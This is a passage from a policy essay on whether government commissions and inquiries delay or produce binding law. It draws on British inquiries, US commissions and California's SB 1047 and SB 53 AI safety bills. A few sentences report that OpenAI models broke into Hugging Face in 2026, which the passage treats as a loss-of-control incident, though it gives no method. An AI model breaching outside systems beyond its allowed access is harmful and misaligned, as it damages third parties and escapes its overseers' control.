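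This is in some tension with his later finding that blame avoidance influences when ministers appoint inquiries. Ministers may overestimate how much an inquiry protects them. They may also care more about what their colleagues and the press think than about the kind of public opinion an online experiment can measure. The credibility result should worry reformers too, because it suggests a report may do little to persuade people who dislike its conclusions.

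American experiments on presidential commissions point the same way. David Ryan Miller described four of them in The Conversation. In one, participants read about a policy that encouraged police departments to use independent investigators when officers kill civilians. The researchers assigned them at random to four versions of the text:

- The federal government issued the policy.
- President Obama issued it.
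- Obama issued it on the recommendation of his Task Force on 21st Century Policing.
- Obama issued it on the task force's recommendation, and the text also described the expertise of its leaders.

People who read that Obama had relied on the task force approved of his handling of police and community relations no more than people who read that he had acted alone. The two groups also had about the same confidence in the fairness of independent investigations. The other three experiments led to the same conclusion. All four experiments concerned Obama, so the results may not apply to other presidents, and the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

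These experiments are better evidence about whether a commission builds support for a policy than about whether it delays one. In the policing experiment, every group read about a policy the government had already adopted, so the experiment didn't cover the situation the long-grass claim describes, in which a president appoints a commission instead of acting. Miller and his colleagues suggest that a commission can let a president satisfy a demand for action symbolically and with little effort, but the experiments didn't test this.

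### How a commission can outlast a window

An example with invented numbers shows how a commission can delay a law without affecting attention. Suppose attention to an accident halves every three months, and a law can pass only while attention is at least a quarter of its peak. A commission starts work on the day of the accident and takes 12 months to report.

| Months after the accident | Attention, as a share of its peak (invented) | Could a law pass? |
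|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Yes; the commission starts work |
| 3 | 50% | Yes |
| 6 | 25% | Yes, but only just |
| 9 | 12.5% | No |
| 12 | 6.25% | No; the commission reports |

The window lasts six months, and the commission reports when attention is at one sixteenth of its peak. More generally, if attention halves every h months and a law needs a share s of peak attention, the window lasts

W = h × log₂(1/s)

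months. In the example h is 3 and s is 1/4, so W is 3 × 2, or 6. If legislators wait for the report, a commission that takes longer than W will miss the window.

The commission in this example has no effect on h, so attention fades at the same rate with or without it. A researcher who measured press coverage for eight weeks, as Sulitzeanu-Kenan did, would find it at about 65 per cent of its peak either way and correctly conclude that the commission had not made attention fade faster. But legislators who waited for the report would still have missed their chance. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's result is therefore good evidence against the attention form of the claim but leaves the postponement form open.

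The example also shows how the law could still pass despite the delay. If the commission published an interim report after four months, attention would still be at about 40 per cent of its peak. A final report could also revive attention, though in this case it would have to quadruple it to reach the threshold. Inquiries sometimes return to the news. Williams describes how lawyers questioning Post Office officials, whose organisation had wrongly accused its branch managers of theft, made "quite a spectacle" on television. A second accident could also create another chance to pass the law, and a commission's finished proposals would then be ready to use.

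Real attention fades less neatly than this. Coverage in the 2007 study fell steeply at first and then more slowly. The threshold also varies, because a law that nobody opposes needs much less attention to pass than one a powerful industry is fighting.

Even if legislators wait, the commission has prevented a law only if they would otherwise have passed one. Suppose the chance of a law during the window was 30 per cent without a commission, and waiting cuts it to 10 per cent. The commission then makes a law less likely overall unless its report adds at least 20 percentage points to the chance of one later. But if the chance was only 2 per cent, as with a bill that the president has promised to veto, legislators lost very little by waiting. Critics of commissions often assume that reform was close, while defenders often assume that it was hopeless. Researchers could test these assumptions by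 recording how many votes a bill had on the day the government announced the commission.

### How long British inquiries take

Real inquiries often take much longer than 12 months. Flinders gives an average of two and a half years and a maximum of more than 13, and says the public and the media have often lost interest by the time an inquiry publishes its final report. Williams gives a similar average, but it comes from a 2017 report by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, and inquiries have become longer since. McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) find in the institute's newer report, *Public inquiries*, that inquiries have grown steadily longer over several decades.

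Averages like this can be too low because the final length of an unfinished inquiry isn't known. The inquiry into undercover policing, which the government announced in 2015, was still far from finished in July 2026. It took five years to hold its first hearing, partly because of a dispute with London's police over what information to disclose. Boris Johnson announced the Covid-19 inquiry in May 2021, and its first public hearing was in June 2023. McKee and colleagues did not expect its final report before 2027.

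These delays matter politically because the people in charge change. The inquiry into the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, took seven years. In that time Britain had five prime ministers, and seven secretaries of state ran the department responsible for the inquiry. McKee and colleagues write that political momentum for reform can fade during long inquiries, and that the ministers who set them up are rarely still in post to carry out the recommendations. A committee of the Scottish Parliament, quoted by Williams, said that governments may use inquiries to put off dealing with an issue.

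But Grenfell also shows that a government can act before an inquiry finishes. Ministers banned combustible cladding on new high-rise flats in England in 2018, and Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022, more than two years before the inquiry's final report. Pressure on the government continued because the fire had killed 72 people and thousands of others were living in buildings with similar cladding. An inquiry gives ministers a reason to wait, but some disasters make waiting very difficult.

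Victims often demand inquiries, which critics who see them as a government trick also have to explain. McKee and colleagues count 63 inquiries launched across the UK in the 20 years from 2005, up from 41 in the previous 20, and a record 27 under way in December 2025. Many followed long campaigns by victims and families whom earlier investigations had failed. Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggests that campaigners may accept less attention in the short term in return for an authoritative and critical report later. That can be sensible if they want the truth about what happened, but it is riskier if they want a new law, because they may have to win the public's attention again.

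### How many recommendations governments adopt

British governments have adopted only a minority of what inquiries recommend. The Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, reviewed 29 earlier inquiries dating back to 1994. It found that only 302 of their more than 1,400 recommendations, roughly one in five, had led to action, according to McKee and colleagues.

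Governments implement a much smaller share of the recommendations from some inquiries. A year after the Brook House inquiry ended, its chair, Kate Eves, said the government had implemented one of her 33 recommendations. Williams cites a BBC report that it was unclear whether ministers had accepted another 23.

Accepting a recommendation doesn't guarantee action either. In 2014, a House of Lords committee reviewed the law on inquiries. Flinders reports that the government accepted 33 of the committee's recommendations but had failed to implement 19 of them ten years later.

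Failure to act on an inquiry's recommendations can cost lives. A second Lords committee, which reported in September 2024, heard that the Grenfell fire might have been prevented if the government had followed the recommendations of a 2013 inquest into an earlier fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block. It also heard that acting on a 2001 inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol might have made later deaths at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire less likely. These claims are hard to prove, but they are very serious criticisms of the inquiry system, because investigators had already identified the dangers and the government did not do enough about them.

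One reason is that nobody has had the job of checking whether governments act on recommendations. Lord Norton, who chaired the 2024 committee, told the Lords that there was "no means of ensuring that recommendations are acted on" (Allott, *Lord Bichard*, 2025). His committee wanted deadlines for inquiries and a new parliamentary committee to monitor what governments do with their reports, according to UK Parliament's *Lords committee calls for major overhaul of public inquiries* (2024). The government has since set up a web page to track recommendations, but in December 2025 it still had no full list of past ones and had detailed dashboards for only four inquiries. Langstaff kept the infected blood inquiry open after its main report so that he could monitor the government's response.

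The low adoption rate fits the long-grass claim, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because most recommendations are not proposals for binding rules. Many are for a hospital or police force to change its training or keep better records. A simple count gives each of these the same weight as an act of Parliament, so an inquiry that led to one major law and 60 ignored suggestions would look like a failure. Some recommendations may also be impractical or out of date by the time they appear. The 302 adopted recommendations from 29 inquiries still average about ten per inquiry. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Emma Norris of the Institute for Government told the Lords that implementation was "ad hoc" but that inquiries do lead to change, and gave stricter criminal record checks as an example.

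The adoption rate also has no baseline. To show that inquiries drain the pressure for reform, researchers would need to know how many of the same changes governments make after similar disasters without an inquiry. If governments typically made two, an inquiry that led to ten would be a success, however many recommendations ministers ignored. Williams found no systematic evaluation of what inquiries achieve. He lists laws that followed them, including the restrictions on handguns after Dunblane, but says it is hard to know whether Parliament would have passed those laws anyway.

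## When do commissions lead to binding law?

A commission helps most when the politicians who could block a law already want one but disagree about what to put in it. It helps much less when one of them would rather have no law. In some famous cases, a commission reported quickly and its members agreed, but Congress still did very little.

### Tama's focal point

The political scientist Jordan Tama makes the most thorough case for commissions in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*. He accepts that presidents often appoint them to relieve political pressure, but argues that they can still bring about reform. After a disaster, politicians are embarrassed to do nothing, yet each party prefers its own bill. If respected members of both parties unanimously recommend one plan, politicians have a proposal that looks sound and is safe to support. Tama calls this a focal point, an option that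 people settle on because each expects the others to do the same.

Some invented numbers show when this can work.

| Outcome (invented values) | Value to party A | Value to party B |
|---|---|---|
| Party A's bill | 3 | 1 |
| Party B's bill | 1 | 3 |
| No law, in quiet times | 2 | 2 |
| No law, after a disaster | 0 | 0 |

In quiet times each party will block the other's bill because it prefers no law to that bill. After a disaster both parties would rather have either bill than no law, but each may hold out for its own. A commission can end the standoff by endorsing one bill or a compromise. But if party B still prefers no law to party A's bill after the disaster, it will block that bill, and a commission's report won't help unless it changes what party B wants.

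The federal AI bills of 2026 faced both kinds of obstacle. Legislators disagreed on how far a federal law should override state laws, but many of them wanted some law, so a commission might have helped them agree. The president, however, called the danger a hoax, and a commission could have done little about that.

### What Tama counted

In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), Tama tested his theory on all 51 commissions that reported on American national security between 1981 and 2006. To qualify, a commission had to be temporary and purely advisory, include at least one private citizen, and have a mandate to report within four years. He divided them into crisis commissions, which the president or Congress created in response to a disaster or scandal, and agenda commissions, which they created at other times to advance a policy goal.

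He measured a commission's influence by whether the government adopted its main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. As a second measure, he asked commission members, their staff and government officials, in 209 interviews, to rate a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, report a median score of 2.95. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women's roles in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

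Crisis commissions had more influence than agenda commissions, even after Tama controlled for other differences between them. Commissions were also more influential when the executive branch created them rather than Congress, and when their mandates were narrow. Tama thinks executive commissions can finish before the opportunity for reform passes because they start sooner and their members are less partisan. He also argues that a commission's influence depends more on its political credibility than on its expertise. This is a little surprising, because a task force's endorsement didn't increase public approval of a policy in the experiments, but legislators may value political cover even if it doesn't impress voters.

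Tama also cites an older study by Thomas Wolanin, who followed 99 commissions and found that the government acted on at least one important recommendation from about half of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for British inquiries, where roughly one recommendation in five led to action, because a commission can count as a success in Wolanin's study even if the government ignores most of its report. If a commission makes three important recommendations and each independently has a one-in-five chance of being adopted, the chance that the government adopts at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, which is close to Wolanin's figure.

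### Is it the commission or the crisis?

Tama's comparison shows how much a crisis helps a commission. His data include no crises without commissions, so they can't show how much a commission helps after a crisis, which is what a government deciding whether to appoint one needs to know. Suppose Congress passed reforms after 60 per cent of crises and in 10 per cent of quiet periods, whether or not a commission was sitting. Crisis commissions would then look six times as successful as agenda commissions, even though commissions had no effect on whether reforms passed.

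Tama partly allows for this. He uses case studies of eight terrorism commissions, rather than statistics, to test the rival hypothesis that commissions rarely cause change. He also describes the Robb-Silberman Commission, which President George W. Bush created in 2004 after investigators failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Bush mainly wanted to defuse the issue before an election. In March 2005 the commission made 74 proposals, including a new security division in the Justice Department and an FBI security service under the budgetary authority of the national intelligence director. Officials told Tama that the White House had not considered such large changes before the report, and the FBI's director opposed the change to his agency. Bush ordered both anyway. This is good evidence that the commission had an effect of its own, because it introduced the ideas to the president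 and he overruled people who would otherwise have stopped them.

The interview scores are weaker evidence. Loch Johnson, a reviewer in the roundtable by Holsti and colleagues, points out that some scores rest on as few as two interviews, and the median is six. A terrorism commission chaired by Paul Bremer scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, but Johnson thinks it had more effect, though he worked for it and so isn't neutral. Vishwanathan (2012), in his review *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, also worries that interviewees' answers could skew the scores.

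Comparing commissions that followed the same crisis is more informative, because the crisis can't explain differences in their results. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in 1998, an executive panel under Admiral William Crowe led to important improvements in embassy security, while Bremer's congressional commission led to no reform. But Crowe's task was also easier, since few politicians object to protecting embassies.

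The Hart-Rudman Commission's main proposal was received very differently before and after a crisis. In early 2001 the commission warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency, but journalists and the new administration mostly ignored it. After the attacks that September, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on the proposal, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. The commission had almost no effect on its own, but its report gave legislators a ready proposal when they wanted one, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

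Tama's definition of reform includes changes in military plans and agency budgets. He observes in *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* that reforms inspired by commissions often centralise policymaking and help presidents assert power over agencies. Companies have much less reason to welcome outside audits or penalties than presidents have to welcome these reforms. The closest of his cases to an AI safety law is probably the commission on the Lockerbie bombing, which reported in May 1990. Within six months, Congress passed the Aviation Security Improvement Act, which put duties on airlines and airports as well as reorganising the government's own security work.

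### The 9/11 Commission and the families

The 9/11 Commission succeeded without two of the advantages in Tama's theory, creation by the executive and a narrow mandate. It also started late, because President Bush resisted an independent inquiry for months. Relatives of the dead, most prominently four widows from New Jersey, did much to change his mind. Congress created the commission in November 2002, and the families later helped it win a two-month extension and public testimony from Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser.

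The 9/11 Commission's five Republicans and five Democrats issued a unanimous report on 22 July 2004. Almost three years had passed since the attacks, but a presidential election campaign created new pressure to act. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, endorsed the recommendations at once, which gave President Bush a strong reason not to look slower to respond. In September, Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to carry out the commission's proposals, and in October the Senate passed a separate intelligence bill by 96 votes to 2. The legislation stalled in November when two House committee chairmen objected, and the victims' families and commissioners campaigned to revive it. Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on 17 December, less than five months after the report.

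After the commission formally closed, its members kept working with private money and publicly graded the government's progress. By contrast, Harold Brown of the Aspin-Brown Commission admitted to Tama that his panel had made no "big push" for its recommendations.

The Act was still weaker than the commission wanted. It created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the spy agencies, but the Defense Department's allies in Congress limited the director's control over budgets and staff. Tama counts the adoption of a proposal as success, even if the government later carries it out badly, because commissions have usually disbanded by then. That is a fair way to judge a commission, but safety also depends on whether the rule works.

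The PATRIOT Act passed within weeks of the same attacks. It needed no commission because few legislators wanted to oppose it. The families' commission helped a reform that powerful agencies and committee chairmen resisted.

Politicians also have to agree to create a commission. After a mob attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Tama wrote in *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion* that a commission might enable reform, though it could also let some Republican senators claim to be acting while they voted to acquit President Trump. The House passed a bill for a commission modelled on the one for 9/11, but Senate Republicans blocked it. In December 2022, after hearings by a House committee, Congress tightened the rules for counting presidential votes anyway.

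### Fast reports, little legislation

The Kerner Commission on the riots of 1967 took only seven months, and none of its members dissented. Its report sold more than two million copies. It blamed white society for creating and maintaining the ghettos, and called for spending on jobs and housing. President Johnson was unwilling to support that spending while he was paying for the Vietnam War, and he largely ignored the report. Tama's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Wilson Quarterly, 2011) concludes that the report led to no significant change in policy.

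That judgement is a little too harsh. The commission had recommended a national law against housing discrimination, and one of its members, Senator Edward Brooke, was already sponsoring one with Walter Mondale. On 4 March 1968, days after the report came out, the Senate voted to end a filibuster against the bill, and it passed the bill a week later. The House followed on 10 April, six days after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. It is very hard to say how much of this the commission caused. But the recommendation that became law was the one that already had a bill and a sponsor in the Senate, and it cost the government far less than the others.

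President Barack Obama appointed a commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster in May 2010, a month after an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The House voted 420 to 1 to let the commission subpoena evidence, but the Senate never agreed. The seven members still produced a unanimous report in under eight months, releasing it on 11 January 2011. By then engineers had sealed the well, and Republicans who wanted more drilling had just taken control of the House.

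Congress did not create the independent safety authority the commission wanted, and it left in place the $75 million limit on an oil company's liability for damages. The House had passed a drilling safety bill in July 2010, before the report, but the Senate never passed it. In 2012 Congress adopted the commission's proposal to send 80 per cent of the spill's water-pollution fines to the Gulf region, which the region's Republicans could support too. Former commissioners set up a group to lobby for its other recommendations, and in April of that year the group gave Congress a D. The members had done most of what Tama recommends, so their failure is good evidence that persistence can't make up for a lack of support in Congress.

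Binding rules can follow a commission's report without a new statute, as they did after the Kemeny Commission. President Jimmy Carter appointed it two weeks after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Congress gave it subpoena power, and it reported at the end of October. Its members couldn't agree on a moratorium on new reactors, and Carter rejected their proposal to replace the five heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with one administrator. But the regulator already had the power to write binding rules. In 1980 it required plants to have approved emergency plans for the surrounding area in order to operate, and ordered changes in equipment and operator training.

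The Kemeny Commission was only partly responsible for those rules. The regulator's staff had published a list of lessons in July 1979, and many of the changes came from that list. Interior Department officials similarly began tightening drilling rules before the Deepwater commission reported. In both cases, an agency with power over an industry could act without waiting for Congress. But agency rules are easier to undo than statutes. The Interior Department issued a stricter rule on well control in 2016 and loosened it in 2019.

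### A law that did not wait

When John McCain proposed a commission on the financial crisis in 2008, Barack Obama called the idea "the oldest Washington stunt in the book". As president, Obama signed the law that created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Congress told the commission to report by 15 December 2010, but it finished on 27 January 2011. Obama had already signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main legislative response to the crisis, on 21 July 2010.

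The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report can't have led to the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law six months earlier. Waiting for the report didn't noticeably delay the law either, so the case is a counterexample to the claim that legislators will use a pending report as a reason to wait. The Treasury had published a plan in June 2009, and Democrats needed only a few Republican votes in the Senate, so they had little need for a bipartisan proposal that both parties could rally around.

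The commission would have been a poor one anyway, because its members split along party lines. All six Democratic appointees approved the report and all four Republican appointees dissented. Three of the dissenters blamed a mixture of causes, and the fourth blamed government housing policy. In December 2010, a former director of another presidential commission wrote for the Hoover Institution that the panel was "essentially disintegrating". The commission had subpoena power and a large staff, but the evidence it gathered did not bring the two sides together.

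### Warnock: a binding law without a disaster

The birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), surprised the public in 1978 but harmed no one. As with the release of ChatGPT, people wanted rules because of a new capability rather than an accident. In July 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what to do about IVF and research on human embryos.

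In July 1984 the committee recommended creating a licensing authority with statutory powers and making it a crime to keep embryos alive outside the body for more than 14 days. Some biologists defended that limit because the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears at about that time. Warnock also wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting days. Three of the 16 members dissented because they opposed all embryo research.

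One recommendation became law within a year. In January 1985 newspapers reported that a British woman, Kim Cotton, had been paid to bear a child for another couple, and Parliament banned commercial surrogacy agencies that July. The rest took until November 1990, when the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act created the licensing authority and made the 14-day limit law. This supports the weak form of the incident claim, because the same report led to a law much faster where a scandal had drawn attention to the problem.

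The delay affected which rule Parliament chose. In February 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but opponents kept it from passing. Scientists and patients then campaigned for the research, and in April 1990 the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow it under licence. Supporters of the research will think Parliament was wise to wait, while opponents will think industry and scientists used the time to win. During the delay, the Medical Research Council and the doctors' professional body provided some oversight through a voluntary licensing scheme.

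A commission's proposal can become law much faster than it did in Britain, or not at all. The Australian state of Victoria also set up an inquiry into IVF in 1982, and passed a law in 1984. In the United States, a federal ethics board accepted embryo research up to 14 days in 1979, but the government let the board lapse the next year and Congress never made the limit law. The limit was much the same in Britain and the United States, so its quality can't explain why only Britain adopted it. British ministers had committed to legislation and, unlike an American president, could count on time in the legislature to pass it.

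The six-year delay was tolerable partly because embryo research moved slowly. No laboratory came close to keeping an embryo alive for 14 days until 2016. AI has moved faster. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

### What survives after the report

Alastair Stark, who studies how governments learn from crises, thinks critics focus too much on whether a government implements an inquiry's recommendations. In *Public Inquiries and Policy Design*, Stark and Yates describe four ways an inquiry can help policy designers: it can open a path to reform, give a proposal legitimacy, supply evidence about what works, or set out how a policy would operate in detail. Even if the government rejects the report, activists can cite it, and it may change how people judge later policies. Their definition of an inquiry includes task forces and expert advisory commissions,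 so the argument isn't limited to British-style investigations of disasters.

The Hart-Rudman proposal, revived after eight months of neglect, fits this account well. So does the 14-day limit, which scientists and regulators in many countries came to treat as a standard. An unsuccessful report can also keep a problem on record until another event makes it urgent.

But claims of this kind of influence are hard to disprove, because almost any report will have readers who cite it. The same problem arises with Tama's account of the Iraq Study Group, whose main recommendations Bush rejected in 2006. Tama counts the group as influential because Obama's campaign based its plan for leaving Iraq on the group's report, while the reviewer Glenn Hastedt thinks he overreaches. Tama interviewed campaign officials, so his claim is more than a guess, but few commissions will count as failures if indirect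 influence is accepted and there is no time limit.

A stricter test would require the commission's report to contain an idea that was missing from earlier bills and later became law. Many good commissions would fail it, because most of their proposals are not new. Tama replies that a commission can matter by giving an old idea bipartisan support. Officials had discussed a national intelligence director since at least 1971, but the idea gained enough support to pass only after the 9/11 Commission endorsed it.

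### Which conditions hold up?

The six cases give only partial support to the usual advice on how to design a commission.

| Body | Time from appointment to report | Did members agree? | What became binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerner | 7 months | Yes | A housing discrimination law already before Congress |
| Kemeny | Under 7 months | Mostly, but not on a moratorium | Rules from the existing nuclear regulator |
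| 9/11 | 20 months | Yes | The 2004 intelligence act |
| Financial Crisis | 20 months | No | Nothing new; Dodd-Frank came first |
| Deepwater Horizon | Under 8 months | Yes | A 2012 law on fines, but no new safety statute |
| Warnock | 24 months | No | A surrogacy law in 1985 and the main act in 1990 |

A short deadline did not guarantee a law. The three quickest commissions led to less new legislation than the 9/11 Commission or the Warnock Committee, which took much longer. What legislators were doing when the report arrived mattered more. The 9/11 report came out during an election campaign in which both candidates wanted to look strong on terrorism. The Deepwater report reached a new House majority that opposed its main proposals. Governments would do better to set a deadline that falls before a particular vote or election than to choose a round number of months.

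Unanimity helps most where both parties have to agree, but even there it isn't essential. Alan Greenspan's commission on Social Security approved its plan 12 to 3 in January 1983, and President Reagan signed a law based on it three months later. The pension fund was about to run short of money, so doing nothing was the worst option for both parties. Obama's 2010 commission on the national debt also had majority support for its plan, from 11 of its 18 members, but Congress faced no such deadline and did not adopt it.

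The power to compel evidence makes an investigation more reliable, but there is little sign that it wins votes. The 9/11 Commission used subpoenas to get records from the aviation authority and the Pentagon. The Financial Crisis commission also had subpoena power and still split along party lines. Warnock's committee did not need this power, because it was making recommendations about a technology rather than investigating a failure. An inquiry into an AI breach would need it much more, because the company holds most of the evidence.

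Draft statutory text and a bill that is certain to advance seem more useful, though the best evidence comes from outside the six cases. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a congressional body that included four sitting members of Congress, published a report on cyber defence. It then issued dozens of draft provisions, and Congress put about 25 of its recommendations into the annual defence bill. President Trump vetoed the bill over other matters, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. Negotiators had settled the text before the SolarWinds hack was disclosed, so the commission's success did not depend on that crisis. The case is an exception to Tama's finding about agenda commissions, although most of the provisions concerned the government's own organisation and powers.

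Lobbying after the report helped the 9/11 Commission but failed for the Deepwater commission. Tama says a commission also needs a champion in government, who may appear only after the report, as Lieberman did for Hart-Rudman. Commissioners can look for a champion while the commission is still at work. Tama also advises commissioners to highlight a few proposals, because journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful.

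Congress can also keep legislators from blocking a commission's proposals through delay. Straus notes that legislation from a commission occasionally gets "fast track" treatment. The best-known example is military base closures, where everyone wanted savings but no legislator wanted to lose a local base. Under the procedure Congress used from 1990, a commission proposed a list, which the president could accept or reject as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted to stop them, so legislators couldn't save a base by waiting. Tama left these commissions out of his data because they had more than advisory power.

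## What have AI commissions and advisory bodies achieved?

Governments and legislatures have set up at least six prominent advisory bodies on AI since 2018, and only California's led within months to a binding safety law for AI developers. The European Union's expert group supplied ideas for a law that passed five years later. A US commission on national security got many of its proposals enacted, but they mostly concerned the government itself. Two bodies in Congress have led to very little legislation. Colorado appointed its task force after passing an AI act, then delayed and replaced the act.

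### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's auditing rules.

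With no federal law, the bill would have set a national standard in practice. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign against it. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* counts 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

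California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, to lead a working group. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their models' risks and outsiders can check it. It also recommended protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events.

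The governor's experts argued that forecasts and historical comparisons count as evidence of danger, as incidents do, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. They also found that evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Legislators who wanted to act before an accident could now cite the experts' conclusions.

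According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), the early 2025 version of Wiener's bill, SB 53, mainly protected whistleblowers and had no reporting or auditing requirements. In July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. An Assembly committee then added more, including outside audits. Newsom signed a reduced version on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

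| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its models | Developer must disclose whether it can | No duty |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish its reasons | Allowed, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments |
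| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | No duty |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who updates the definitions | A state agency, with the new board's approval | The attorney general | The legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |

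For a model that cost $1 billion in computation, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the limit in SB 53. The higher fines would have applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

SB 53 also has some duties that SB 1047 lacked. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models, and gives the public a way to report incidents. The internal-use duty looks well chosen now, since OpenAI had not released the model that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

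### Did the working group rescue binding rules or dilute them?

The working group can't have stalled SB 1047, because Newsom had already vetoed it, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades. The realistic alternative to SB 53 was probably a whistleblower law or no law. Newsom had said he wanted safety rules, but not those in SB 1047, and Tama would expect a commission to help in that situation. The working group's report let Wiener offer Newsom a bill based on advice Newsom had asked for.

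Several people close to the bill credit the working group. Adam Billen, who testified in favour of SB 53, said the consensus had grown out of work by experts, industry and academics, and singled out the group (CalMatters has the transcript). In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), Wiener thanks the governor for convening it. Both men had reason to praise the governor, whose signature they needed or had just received. But the order of events supports them, because the main safety duties entered the bill only after the group's report came out.

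The bill was also easier to accept. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that technology companies were still pushing back, but more quietly than in 2024. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, put the chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of September at roughly 75 per cent. This may have been partly because the bill required little that was new. Senator Scott Wiener's office said it turned voluntary commitments by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into law. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate.

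Critics who think the working group diluted the rules can point to Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Announcing an expert group alongside the veto let him present himself as careful rather than opposed to regulation. Without that option, he might have negotiated changes to the bill and signed it, though there is no direct evidence for this.

Comparing the texts gives stronger evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the duties in SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped, including the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* calls SB 53 a pared-down version of SB 1047. The working group's eight principles include neither a shutdown duty nor a ban on releasing dangerous models, so legislators who wanted either could not cite the experts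 in support. OpenAI endorsed shutdown controls and annual audits in October 2026, which makes the case for dropping them look weaker in hindsight.

But legislators made some of the most important cuts after the report, and at least one cut went against its advice. The San Francisco Public Press judged that SB 53 was strongest in July 2025. The Assembly's appropriations committee, which deliberates in secret, weakened it on 29 August, and more cuts followed by 5 September. The 2 September text, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), still required operators of large computing clusters to collect information about their customers, but the signed law does not. Nor does the law require audits, although Bommasani and colleagues had called outside evaluation key to making companies more transparent. The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the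 Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener could not recall key details of the late changes when a reporter asked him that November.

One of the late cuts mattered within a year. In the July text, a "critical safety incident" included a loss of control that damaged someone's property or financial interests. The signed law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A state official later said the Hugging Face breach fell below the law's threshold, but OpenAI would probably have had to report it under the July wording.

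New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without waiting for an expert working group like California's. The bill was stricter than California's SB 53, but Governor Hochul had it cut back to resemble SB 53 before she let it take effect. The similar outcomes suggest that governors and industry opposition limited how strict the laws could be, and that the working group mattered more for getting California a law at all. The comparison is imperfect because New York was copying California by the end.

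I would not be right to call this proof, but on balance the rescue reading fits the evidence better.

 

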